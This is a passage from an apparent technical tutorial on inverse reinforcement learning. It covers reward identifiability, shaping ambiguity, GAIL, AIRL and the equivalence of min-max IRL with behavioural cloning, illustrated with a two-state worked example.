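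The agent cannot influence its start state, so the shaping terms give it no reason to change its behaviour. The same holds with an entropy bonus. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that shaping lowers the soft Q-function by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between actions, and therefore the policy, do not change.

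Setting Φ = −v and averaging over next states turns the shaping term into the term in the theorem. So if the expert is maximum-entropy optimal, rewards depend on state and action, and α is known, the rewards that produce the same policy differ only by potential shaping. The soft advantage, α log π, is one of these rewards, obtained by shaping the true reward with Φ = V. More rewards are consistent with an expert who only maximises reward, because lowering the reward of any action the expert never takes also keeps the expert's policy optimal.

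Estimating the policy more accurately cannot remove this ambiguity. Score matching on the expert's actions, for example, recovers log π only up to an offset in each state, and even an exact log π would leave v undetermined.

### Scale and temperature

The theorem applies when the temperature α is known. If α is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because multiplying both by the same positive constant leaves π unchanged. The expert's record fits a bonus of 2.77 for B with α = 1 and a bonus of 27.7 with α = 10 equally well, so an observer cannot tell whether the expert prefers B weakly and follows that preference strictly, or prefers B strongly and follows it loosely.

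Observing the expert in other environments does not resolve the ambiguity if α stays the same, because the rescaling works in every environment. For the same reason, the ambiguity does not affect predictions that use the learned reward and the assumed α together. The ambiguity matters when someone combines the learned reward with a quantity in other units. For example, if a designer adds a fixed penalty of 5 for being in B to account for energy use, the agent will avoid B under the first reading of the record and seek it out under the second.

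### When the actions swap effects

Suppose again that "stay" switches the state and "go" keeps it. An agent that plans with the true reward chooses the opposite actions and still heads for B with probability 0.8. Its average true reward per step, after the first, is 0.8 × 2.77 = 2.22.

An agent that plans with r = log π follows the expert's policy π even when the effects of the actions change. With this reward, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations for any transition probabilities, because the sum of π(a|s) over actions is 1 in every state, and the optimal policy is therefore π. In the swapped world this policy leads to B only 0.2 of the time and earns 0.55 per step, while choosing actions by coin toss would earn 1.39. Without the entropy bonus, the agent maximises log π alone, so it always takes the expert's most frequent action, settles in A and earns nothing.

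The general case is just as easy to compute. For any reward that fits the record, the soft value of B still exceeds that of A by d after the swap. From A, "stay" now leads to B, and its soft Q-value exceeds that of "go" by

r(A,stay) − r(A,go) + d/2 = (d/2 − log 4) + d/2 = d − log 4.

The same difference applies in B with the actions swapped, so the odds that the agent heads for B are exp(d)/4 to 1. These odds are 4 to 1 under the true reward, 1 to 4 under log π and 1 to 64 under the reward with reversed values. Since d can be any number, the record from the old world is compatible with every probability of heading for B in the new one.

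This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell, whose result holds in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches. In A, the action "go" has a log π of −0.22, compared with −1.61 for "stay", because "go" led to B. If the learner assigns the −0.22 to moving from A to B, an agent in the swapped world receives it by choosing "stay" and again moves to B with probability 0.8. If the learner assigns it to the action "go", the reward contains the old transition rule and fails when that rule changes.

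### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Whether an ambiguity is a problem depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and colleagues treat a kind of data as sufficient for a use if all rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. They let rewards depend on the next state as well, which adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. The learner can move reward among an action's possible next states as long as the average stays the same, and can assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

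The table lists some of their results for unlimited data. In the noisy comparisons, a person chooses between two trajectories, or two trajectory fragments, picking each with probability proportional to the exponential of its return.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a pure reward maximiser that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
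| Policy of a maximum-entropy optimal expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all start states, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | In some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of one-step rewards | Not always |

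We can learn more about a reward from noisy comparisons than from noise-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, while perfect choices show only which one is better. The same reason explains the difference between experts with and without entropy.

The ambiguity left by a maximum-entropy optimal expert is harmless for imitation in the original environment, because all the rewards that fit the demonstrations (the feasible set) have the same optimal policies there. The same holds for a pure reward maximiser if the learner knows that it uses every optimal action. Without that knowledge, the constant reward also fits, and planning with it could produce any policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities for a state and action differ in a new environment, then for any chosen number, some reward that fits the old data has that number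 as its average value for that state and action in the new environment. The swapped world differs from the old one in all four state–action pairs, so a learner that allows rewards to depend on the next state knows nothing about how the expert would behave there. Skalse and colleagues note that this result depends on the form of the reward. If rewards depend only on state and action, S′-redistribution disappears and the shaping term remains, which in the two-state example reduces to the single number d.

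### What narrows the set

In a record from the swapped world, the expert heads for B with odds of 4 to 1. Setting exp(d)/4 = 4 gives d = log 16, so the learner has the true reward up to a constant.

An expert with a different discount factor serves the same purpose without any change in the dynamics. With a discount factor γ′ in the original world, a reward that fits the first record gives log-odds of heading for B equal to

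log 4 + (γ′ − 0.5)d.

An expert with γ′ = 0.9 heads for B 92% of the time under the true reward and 80% of the time under log π. At γ′ = 0 the expert ignores the future and chooses each action half the time in both states, which shows that the two actions have equal immediate rewards in each state. In principle, any γ′ other than 0.5 is enough to determine d.

Knowing the form of the reward can replace a second record. If the reward depends only on the state, "stay" and "go" must have the same reward in A. Their rewards differ by log 4 − d/2, so d is again log 16. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this kind of restriction to seek rewards that transfer. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for identifying such a reward in an environment with deterministic transitions. Two states are linked if there is a state from which an agent can choose to move to either one. A state-only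 reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. A and B meet this condition because an agent in either state can choose between them.

The restriction is also partly testable. In the two-state example, if the reward depends only on the state, the odds of leaving A must equal the odds of staying in B. An expert who left A four times out of five but stayed in B only half the time would either care about the actions themselves or not be maximum-entropy optimal. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the expert's reward is state-only, because every reward in the set, including log π, produces the same policy and so passes too.

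A fixed time limit also helps identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper that Cao and colleagues describe and extend, considers deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps, a reward that does not change over time and no extra reward at the end. An expert near the end of an episode has fewer steps left to plan for, so the same reward produces different behaviour at different steps.

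Suppose the two-state expert acts for only two steps. On the last step, it chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states, so the two actions earn the same reward within each state. On the first step, it moves to B rather than A with odds of 4 to 1. Those odds must equal exp(γ(r(B) − r(A))), because only the last step's reward remains to be earned after the first step. With γ = 1/2, this gives r(B) − r(A) = 2 log 4 = log 16.

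Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can remain in the start state and can reach every other state within k steps, provided the episode lasts at least k + 1 steps. It fails if every action moves the agent from one of two groups of states to the other. The learner could then add c to the reward in one group and subtract c/γ in the other, and the changes would cancel along any path. Even when the method works, the learner needs many episodes because it must estimate a separate policy for each step.

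### The rank test

With more than two states, checking by hand whether two environments are different enough soon becomes impractical. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the question to the rank of a matrix. Two experts share a reward but act in environments with transition matrices T¹ and T² and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The theorem of Cao and colleagues gives a formula for the reward from each expert. Setting the formulas equal yields one linear equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the soft values of all states in both environments. For n states that makes 2n unknowns. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a:

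[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ]

Adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy, so the rank can be at most 2n − 1. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. For the two-state example and its swapped version, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so the condition holds.

In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the full rank of 35 every time. They also recovered the reward of a gridworld with 100 states from two experts whose moves failed at different rates, and again from two experts who differed only in their discount factors. For experts who differ only in discounting, the test is simply whether the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1. This is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, if such a reward exists.

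Random environments make the test easier to pass, because the agent can influence everything in them. Rolland and colleagues prove that an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent and of the other variables, as the weather does, prevents full identification of the reward, however many experts are observed. When experts cannot change the weather, one who likes sunshine for its own sake behaves exactly like one who does not.

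Such a gap need not prevent transfer. To predict behaviour in a particular new environment, a learner only needs a set of rewards that all produce the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when observing an expert in that environment would not narrow the set further, and they give a second rank condition to check it. If the condition fails, some reward that fits all the demonstrations leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

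One experiment tested this in a gridworld where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts with different wind distributions, further experts added nothing, and the learned reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

In a 400-state model of a firm that invests under random productivity, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. The transfer condition still held for a third, far more volatile environment. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital stock and investment), two experts were enough to identify it exactly, with no free constant, though this result depends on having chosen the right features.

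All these conditions assume that the learner knows the policies exactly. With finite records, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still give an estimate too imprecise to be useful. For example, an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 has odds of 4 to 1 of heading for B, and one with a discount factor of 0.49 has odds of 3.9 to 1. If d is estimated from 1,000 steps by each expert, pooling both states, its standard error is about 11, four times the true value of 2.77. With 1,000 steps from the swapped world instead, the standard error is 0.11.

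Rolland and colleagues give a test that guards against a related problem, errors in the transition matrices. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must exceed a threshold that grows with the possible error. In this example the threshold equals the error bound, and the singular value is 1 for the swapped world and 0.009 for the pair of discount factors. The swapped world therefore passes unless the transition matrices could be badly wrong, while the pair of discount factors passes only if they are known almost perfectly.

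How much a finite set of demonstrations reveals about the reward also depends on which states it covers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the results on recovering reward parameters in their 2024 paper on transferring learned rewards required the data to cover all states adequately. In 2026 they removed this requirement for rewards that are linear in known features, and proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. But they measure that error by the curvature of the fitting objective, so an error in the weights that barely affects the expert's behaviour counts for little, even though it may determine behaviour in a new environment.

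### Choosing one reward from the set

Often there is only one expert, one environment and no reason to trust a restriction on the reward. The learner must then choose how to handle the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they make this choice. Many algorithms use whichever fitting reward they happen to find, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A more cautious method chooses the policy whose worst loss over the fitting rewards is smallest, but this policy is hard to compute and can be too conservative. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the fitting rewards.

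Averaging rewards requires a prior, which gives each reward a weight. Lazzati and Metelli show that if all rewards between −1 and 1 get equal weight, some policies are optimal for a larger share of them than others. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose soft values and soft advantages stay within fixed bounds. They prove that every policy that gives each action at least a set minimum probability is then optimal for the same share of rewards. Under this prior, the average of the fitting rewards is log π, up to scale and an added constant. This is because the fitting rewards differ only in v, by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, and v averages out when the bounds let it range symmetrically around zero.

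This answer is convenient because the learner can compute log π from the demonstrations without a model of the environment. Planning with log π in the original environment also gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. In new environments, it has the weakness shown in the swapped example. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a 10 × 10 grid, reversing the effect of every arrow action. The planned policy largely replayed the expert's actions, even though they now moved the agent the opposite way.

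Replaying is the right choice for an expert who cares about the actions themselves, and a single record is not enough to rule out such an expert. But the prior makes d = 2.77 and d = −2.77 equally plausible, so it gives no weight to the common-sense view that people press buttons for the sake of what happens next. Where that view is sound, it is better to assume a state-only reward, which recovers the truth in the two-state example. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work had found log π unreliable in new environments and had added assumptions for that reason. They argue for log π only where no such assumption is available.

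*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) chooses a reward differently, without an entropy assumption. Its method uses several demonstrators, none of them optimal, and an upper limit on how far each one's reward falls short of optimal. Each limit defines a set of possible rewards, and the learner keeps only the rewards that lie in all the sets, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. A constant reward always meets every limit, so to avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy, known to be worse, by the widest margin.

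Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy scored 0.389 below the best achievable score with one demonstrator and 0.043 below it with all 20. For a maximum-entropy fit to the pooled data, which wrongly assumed that frequent behaviour was good, the gap stayed at about 0.55. The improvement depends on setting the limits correctly, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, they suggest tuning them. They learned and evaluated the reward in the same environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward chosen by the widest margin would still work if the dynamics changed.

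## Adversarial training: learning the reward and a policy together

Finding even one reward that fits the demonstrations can take a lot of computation, because each gradient step on the likelihood requires solving a planning problem. Adversarial methods instead train a policy alongside the reward, improving each a little at a time, and compare the expert with the half-trained policy rather than the optimal one.

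### Log Z as a maximum over samplers

The planning problem enters the likelihood through log Z. Take an energy-based model p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z and any other distribution q, which we can think of as a sampler. Then

(average of −E(x) under q) + H(q) = log Z − KL(q, p),

where H(q) is the entropy of q and KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q log(q/p). Log Z is therefore the largest value the left-hand side can take, reached when q = p. Dai and Du substitute this maximum into the negative log-likelihood. Fitting the energy then becomes a two-player game: minimise over E the maximum over q of

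(average of E under the data) − (average of E under q) + H(q).

When learning from demonstrations, the outcomes are trajectories, the energy is the negative return and the sampler is a policy. If H is the causal entropy, this is the dual of the maximum causal entropy problem. The only difference in adversarial training is that it takes a few steps towards the inner maximum instead of solving for it.

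In the two-state example, let the reward be θ in B and 0 in A, and let the policy head for B with probability σ from either state. Its discounted visits to B add up to 0.8 + σ, and the expert's add up to 1.6. The quantity to minimise over θ and maximise over σ is therefore

θ(σ − 0.8) + 2h(σ),

where h(σ) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities σ and 1 − σ. The solution is θ = log 16 and σ = 0.8, which are the true reward and the expert's policy.

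Without the entropy term, only θ(σ − 0.8) remains. If θ is positive, the best policy has σ = 1, and θ should then fall. If θ is negative, the best policy has σ = 0, and θ should then rise. The game's only solution is θ = 0 and σ = 0.8, so training can recover the expert's policy, but the reward it learns there is zero everywhere.

A sampler that lags behind the energy causes a different problem. For any fixed q, the game's objective is only a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood, and Dai and Du warn that training the energy may lower this bound without improving the fit. Suppose the policy in the example stays at σ = 0.5 while θ changes. The objective is then 1.39 − 0.3θ, which keeps falling as θ rises. At θ = 10 the objective is −1.61, but the negative log-likelihood is 2.01, which is worse than the 1.39 at θ = 0.

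### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied this idea to a real robot. The method learns a cost c, the negative of a reward, and estimates Z by importance sampling, averaging exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories τ drawn from a sampler with density q. Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory. The estimate is unbiased for any q that covers all the trajectories, but its accuracy depends heavily on q. If q is proportional to exp(−c), every term equals Z and one sample is enough.

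A poor sampler can make the estimate of Z useless. In the two-state example with 20 moves and no discounting, each arrival in B multiplies a trajectory's weight by 16. If the sampler chooses each move with a fair coin toss, the standard error is still about as large as Z after 100,000 trajectories.

Earlier sample-based methods kept the sampler fixed. Guided cost learning uses the current policy as the sampler and repeats three steps:

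1. Run the policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to a pool.
2. Adjust the cost, lowering it on the demonstrations and raising it on the pooled trajectories in proportion to their importance weights.
3. Move the policy towards lower cost and higher entropy, with a limit on how far it can move in one round.

The method needs no model of the robot in advance, because the policy update fits simple local dynamics to the recorded motion. Finn and colleagues had to add demonstrations to the pool when estimating Z from small batches. Without the demonstrations, the objective often became unbounded, as it does in the example when σ stays at 0.5.

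Guided cost learning was tested on two robot tasks, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations each. In the first, the robot had to place a dish gently in a rack. A hand-written cost function made it crack a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while a rival method with a fixed sampler never did. In the second task, pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning had a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 10% for the rival method.

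The 84.7% success rate on the pouring task came from running the whole procedure with the cup in its new position, so that the cost and policy adapted together. When the researchers instead trained a new policy on a cost they had already learned, the success rate fell to 34%. They attribute this to the cost explaining the demonstrations only locally. The same test on dish placement, an easier task, gave 100%, so the learned cost did transfer there.

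### A discriminator that knows the sampler's density

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a given x is real data. If the data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q). Ordinary GANs fit D directly with a neural network, because q is usually unknown.

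A policy's density is often known. In their later paper on the connection with GANs, Finn and colleagues therefore put q into the discriminator and learn only p, as an energy-based model:

D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z.

They proved that training this GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning. The discriminator treats Z as one more parameter, and the value that minimises its loss is

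Z = average of exp(−c(τ))/m(τ), with m(τ) = (p(τ) + q(τ))/2,

where the average runs over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. With this Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost is also the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, provided the importance weights stay fixed during differentiation.

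The generator's loss completes the proof. With the loss log(1 − D) − log D, averaged over the generator's own samples, the mixture density cancels and leaves

log Z + (average cost) − H(q).

So the generator minimises expected cost minus entropy. The entropy term that the reward depends on comes from the known density, so it doesn't need to be added separately.

When the two distributions match, D equals 1/2 everywhere, but we can still recover the cost. The log-odds of D are −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so setting them to zero gives c(τ) = −log q(τ) − log Z.

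A researcher who knows q could fit it to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which for a policy is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still be worthwhile if the policy is too simple to represent everything the expert does. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, and the policy can only represent a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood centres the curve on the obstacle. A policy trained against a flexible cost tends to pass on one side, which loses variety but avoids the collision.

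### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon studied what happens when IRL may choose any reward function and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for it. Write ρ for the learner's occupancy measure and ρ_E for the expert's. Per unit of discounted time, the expected reward is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), and the policy's entropy is

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log(ρ(s,a)/ρ(s)).

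IRL then minimises over r the maximum over ρ of

H(ρ) + Σ (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) r(s,a).

The possible occupancy measures form a convex set because linear equations define them. In each equation, the time in a state equals its share of starts plus the discounted inflow from other states. Ho and Ermon also prove that H(ρ) is strictly concave. We can therefore swap the minimum and the maximum, and choose r after ρ. If ρ is too high for some state-action pair, lowering r there without limit sends the objective to minus infinity, and raising r does the same where ρ is too low. Only ρ = ρ_E avoids this, so the reward acts as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the match.

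IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns a policy with the expert's occupancy measure, so a learner that needs only the policy can match occupancy measures directly. But exact matching is a bad idea with a finite record, because it rules out every state–action pair missing from the record. Ho and Ermon relax the matching by adding a penalty on the reward function to the IRL problem. The choice of penalty determines how the mismatch between ρ and ρ_E is measured. A penalty that restricts the reward to weighted sums of known features, with bounded weights, gives feature matching. The penalty behind generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate.

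Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's probability that a state–action pair came from the expert. It maximises

Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)).

Setting the derivative to zero separately for each pair gives D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). A reinforcement learning step then updates the policy with −log(1 − D) as its reward, and the discriminator trains again. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 1/2 for every pair, so the reward is the constant log 2 and does not distinguish between policies. GAIL's discriminator does not contain the policy's density, so it has no separate term that would give the expert's reward.

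The table shows the optimal discriminators for the two-state example. The last column is for a discriminator of the form exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), which includes the policy's action probabilities, π.

| State and action | GAIL's D against a coin-tossing policy | GAIL's D at the optimum | f at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.19 | 0.50 | −1.61 |
| A, go | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| B, stay | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
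| B, go | 0.33 | 0.50 | −1.61 |

Stopping GAIL early does not recover the reward either. When the discriminator is trained against the coin-tossing policy, it scores "A, go" below one half, even though "go" is the expert's usual choice in A, because the coin-tossing policy spends more time in A than the expert does.

GAIL worked well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon compared it with cloning and two feature-based methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon set the weight on the entropy term to zero for every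 task except the reaching arm, which fits the two-state game, where entropy is necessary for recovering the reward but not for matching the expert.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to recover a reward that still works when the dynamics change. They found that a discriminator for whole trajectories trained very poorly, because its estimates had high variance. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps:

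D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)).

At the optimum the policy matches the expert and D is 1/2, so f = log π(a|s), the reward that replayed the old actions in the swapped world. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Because g depends only on the state, it cannot represent which action the expert preferred. The shaping term has to represent those preferences through the states the actions lead to.

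In the two-state example, a state-only reward is identifiable. Setting f equal to log π gives h(B) − h(A) = 2.77, which is the true difference in soft value, and g(B) − g(A) = 2.77, which is the true difference in reward.

The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so this reward again includes the entropy bonus.

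Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value, each up to a constant. They assume that the expert is maximum-entropy optimal, the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the environment links all the states together, as in the theorem on state-only rewards. They also prove a converse, that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under every possible dynamics.

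The researchers tested transfer by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze, they moved the opening in a wall to the other side. The new policy scored −8.8 with a reward that depended only on the state and −31.2 with one that could also depend on the action, compared with −8.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. In the other test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run had to move with two of its legs disabled. The new policy scored 130 with the state-only reward and −41 with the reward that could also depend on the action, compared with 316 with the true reward. Restricting the reward to the state improved transfer in both tests, but on the robot the resulting policy scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

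### Disputes about the assumptions

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects later criticisms of AIRL. Other researchers reported that AIRL imitated poorly and that its rewards often failed to transfer, and some called the condition it places on the environment too idealised.

Random transitions cause the clearest theoretical problem. The discriminator takes the next state as an input, and at the optimum it must output 1/2 for every next state that can occur. This requires f(s,a,s′) = log π(a|s) whichever next state follows, so h must be equal in all the states the action might lead to. Soft values usually differ between those states, so the true reward and soft value are not the discriminator's optimum. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The average of f over next states is the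 advantage if g and h are correct, but training the discriminator does not make them correct.

A related weakness of the condition on the environment is that it does not distinguish transitions the agent chooses from those that happen by chance. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues quote, two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step with positive probability. Suppose that in the two-state example a coin toss decides whether the agent moves to A or B, whatever action it takes. A and B are linked, but no state-only reward gives the agent a reason to prefer either action, so we cannot infer the difference in reward between A and B from its behaviour.

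Zhang and colleagues instead require P − I to have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. However, the coin-toss environment also meets this condition, since every entry of P is 1/2 and P − I has rank 1. P averages over the expert's actions, but a reward can be identified only from differences between actions.

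The test can also fail when the reward is recoverable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the agent can never leave two of them and moves from the third to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank is 1, below the required 2. The reward cannot be recovered if chance decides where the agent goes, but if the expert chooses its destination, the equal probabilities imply that all three states have the same soft value, which determines the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues' condition for deterministic environments avoids this confusion because it counts only states that the agent can choose between.

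The other reply concerns the algorithm that trains the policy. Critics had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds its own entropy bonus, and still found poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learned reward then contains an extra term, the expected log-probability of the next action, which depends on the training environment's dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose standard objective has no such bonus, and using SAC only to train the policy in the new environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination and argues that PPO recovers the reward more stably because it trains on the current policy's behaviour.

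The proof assumes an expert who maximises reward alone. If the expert also values entropy, with the same temperature as the learner, the extra term cancels. The recommendation still makes sense because AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds a second one. When the policy matches the expert, f − log π is zero everywhere, and the second bonus makes the policy more random. Neither argument helps if the expert's true reward depends on actions, for example because movement uses energy.

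### Training a generative model with inverse reinforcement learning

The same game can improve image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) treats this process as a policy. The state is the partly cleaned image and the step number, and the action is the next image. Ordinary training resembles behavioural cloning, because the model copies a prescribed path from noise to data. If the model takes 10 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones, it leaves that path and its errors accumulate.

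Yoon and colleagues train the diffusion model together with an energy, and use the negative energy of the final image as the reward. Their objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the energy-based model minus the divergence from the diffusion model to the energy-based model. The partition function cancels, which leaves the game between the energy and the sampler. The entropy of the finished images is hard to compute, so they use a bound that needs only the entropy of each step. They use value functions to train one step at a time.

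On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this training lowered a 10-step model's Fréchet inception distance from 35.85 to 3.19 (lower is better). The original 1,000-step model scored 3.21. On 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images, the distance for 10 steps fell from 50.27 to 2.68.

Their experiments also measure how the entropy term affects the samples and the energy. Without it, the image scores worsened only slightly, to 3.77 on CIFAR-10 and 2.72 on ImageNet, but the energy became much worse. In a test of detecting defective objects in photographs, where 100 is a perfect score and 50 is guessing, the energy scored 97.0 with the entropy term and 67.9 without it. In a two-dimensional test, the samples were again almost as good without the term, but the energy was much worse at separating data from noise. The two-state game is an extreme case of this pattern, with a perfect policy and a reward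 of zero.

### What remains after training

All these methods produce a policy or a sampler, but they differ in whether they also leave a usable reward.

| Method | Policy or sampler | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | A controller for the situation it trained in | A cost that may be reliable only near the sampled trajectories |
| GAIL | A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure | None: the discriminator is constant at the optimum |
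| AIRL with an unrestricted f | A policy that imitates the expert | The soft advantage, tied to the old dynamics |
| AIRL with a state-only g | A policy that imitates the expert | The true reward up to a constant, if the assumptions hold |
| Joint training of a diffusion model and an energy | A fast image generator | An energy for the density of the data |

Someone who needs only the policy has little reason to prefer AIRL to GAIL, because Fu and colleagues found that the two imitate about equally well when the environment stays the same. In all of these methods, the training signal changes whenever the policy does, which makes training delicate. Two-stage methods avoid this by first fitting an energy to the demonstrations and then keeping it fixed while the policy trains.

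## When fitting a reward is the same as fitting the policy

A learner can avoid the game between reward and policy by treating the policy as a function of the reward. Each reward r has exactly one maximum-entropy optimal policy, π_r, so the learner can try a reward, compute π_r and check how probable the expert's recorded actions are under it. Fitting a reward is then maximum likelihood over a family of policies, as is behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out exactly when the two problems are the same.

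### The equivalence theorem

Their setting has a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. The likelihood loss of a reward r on one demonstration is

−Σ log π_r(a_t|s_t).

Maximum causal entropy IRL and adversarial training use a different loss, the min-max loss:

J(r) − Σ r(s_t,a_t)

Here J(r) is the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward under r plus the entropy bonus. The loss compares J(r) with the demonstration's reward under r. It gets its name because the learner chooses r to minimise an expression that contains a maximum over policies.

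The theorem has two parts:

1. For any class of rewards, minimising the min-max loss over the class is equivalent to maximising likelihood over the policies π_r that the class induces. With unlimited data this holds in every environment. With a finite number of demonstrations it holds if the transitions are deterministic.
2. For any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, behavioural cloning over the class is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards α log π. This holds for any transitions and any amount of data.

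"Equivalent" means that the candidates in the two problems match one to one, and that one loss is α times the other. The matching in part 1 requires counting all rewards that differ only by potential shaping as a single candidate. The theorem doesn't assume that the expert is maximum-entropy optimal. If no reward in the class explains the expert, both methods yield the policy whose trajectory distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's.

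Part 2 has a short proof. Under the reward α log π, the policy π is maximum-entropy optimal and every soft value is zero. J is therefore zero, and the min-max loss is −α Σ log π(a_t|s_t).

The proof of part 1 starts from the soft Bellman equation, which without discounting gives

α log π_r(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + E[V(s′)] − V(s_t).

Write δ_t for V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s′)], the difference between the soft value of the state that followed and the average over the states that could have followed. Replace E[V(s′)] by V(s_{t+1}) − δ_t and add up the steps. The soft values cancel between neighbouring steps, except V(s_1) at the start, which equals J(r) plus a similar term δ_0 for the draw of the start state. The result is the return decomposition:

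J(r) − Σ r(s_t,a_t) + Σ δ_t = −α Σ log π_r(a_t|s_t)

The min-max loss plus the sum of the δ terms is therefore α times the likelihood loss. If the transitions and the start state are deterministic, every δ is zero. Otherwise each δ has mean zero, so the two losses agree in the limit of unlimited data.

The two-state example shows the same identity with discounting. Its min-max loss for a reward of θ in B was 2 log(1 + exp(θ/2)) − 0.8θ. To get the likelihood loss, recall that the model heads for B with probability σ = exp(θ/2)/(1 + exp(θ/2)), that the expert does so four times out of five, and that the discounted weights of the steps add up to 2. The loss is

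−2(0.8 log σ + 0.2 log(1 − σ)),

and substituting σ turns it into the min-max loss exactly. Someone who fitted θ by IRL and someone who fitted σ by cloning would be minimising the same function.

### The part played by luck

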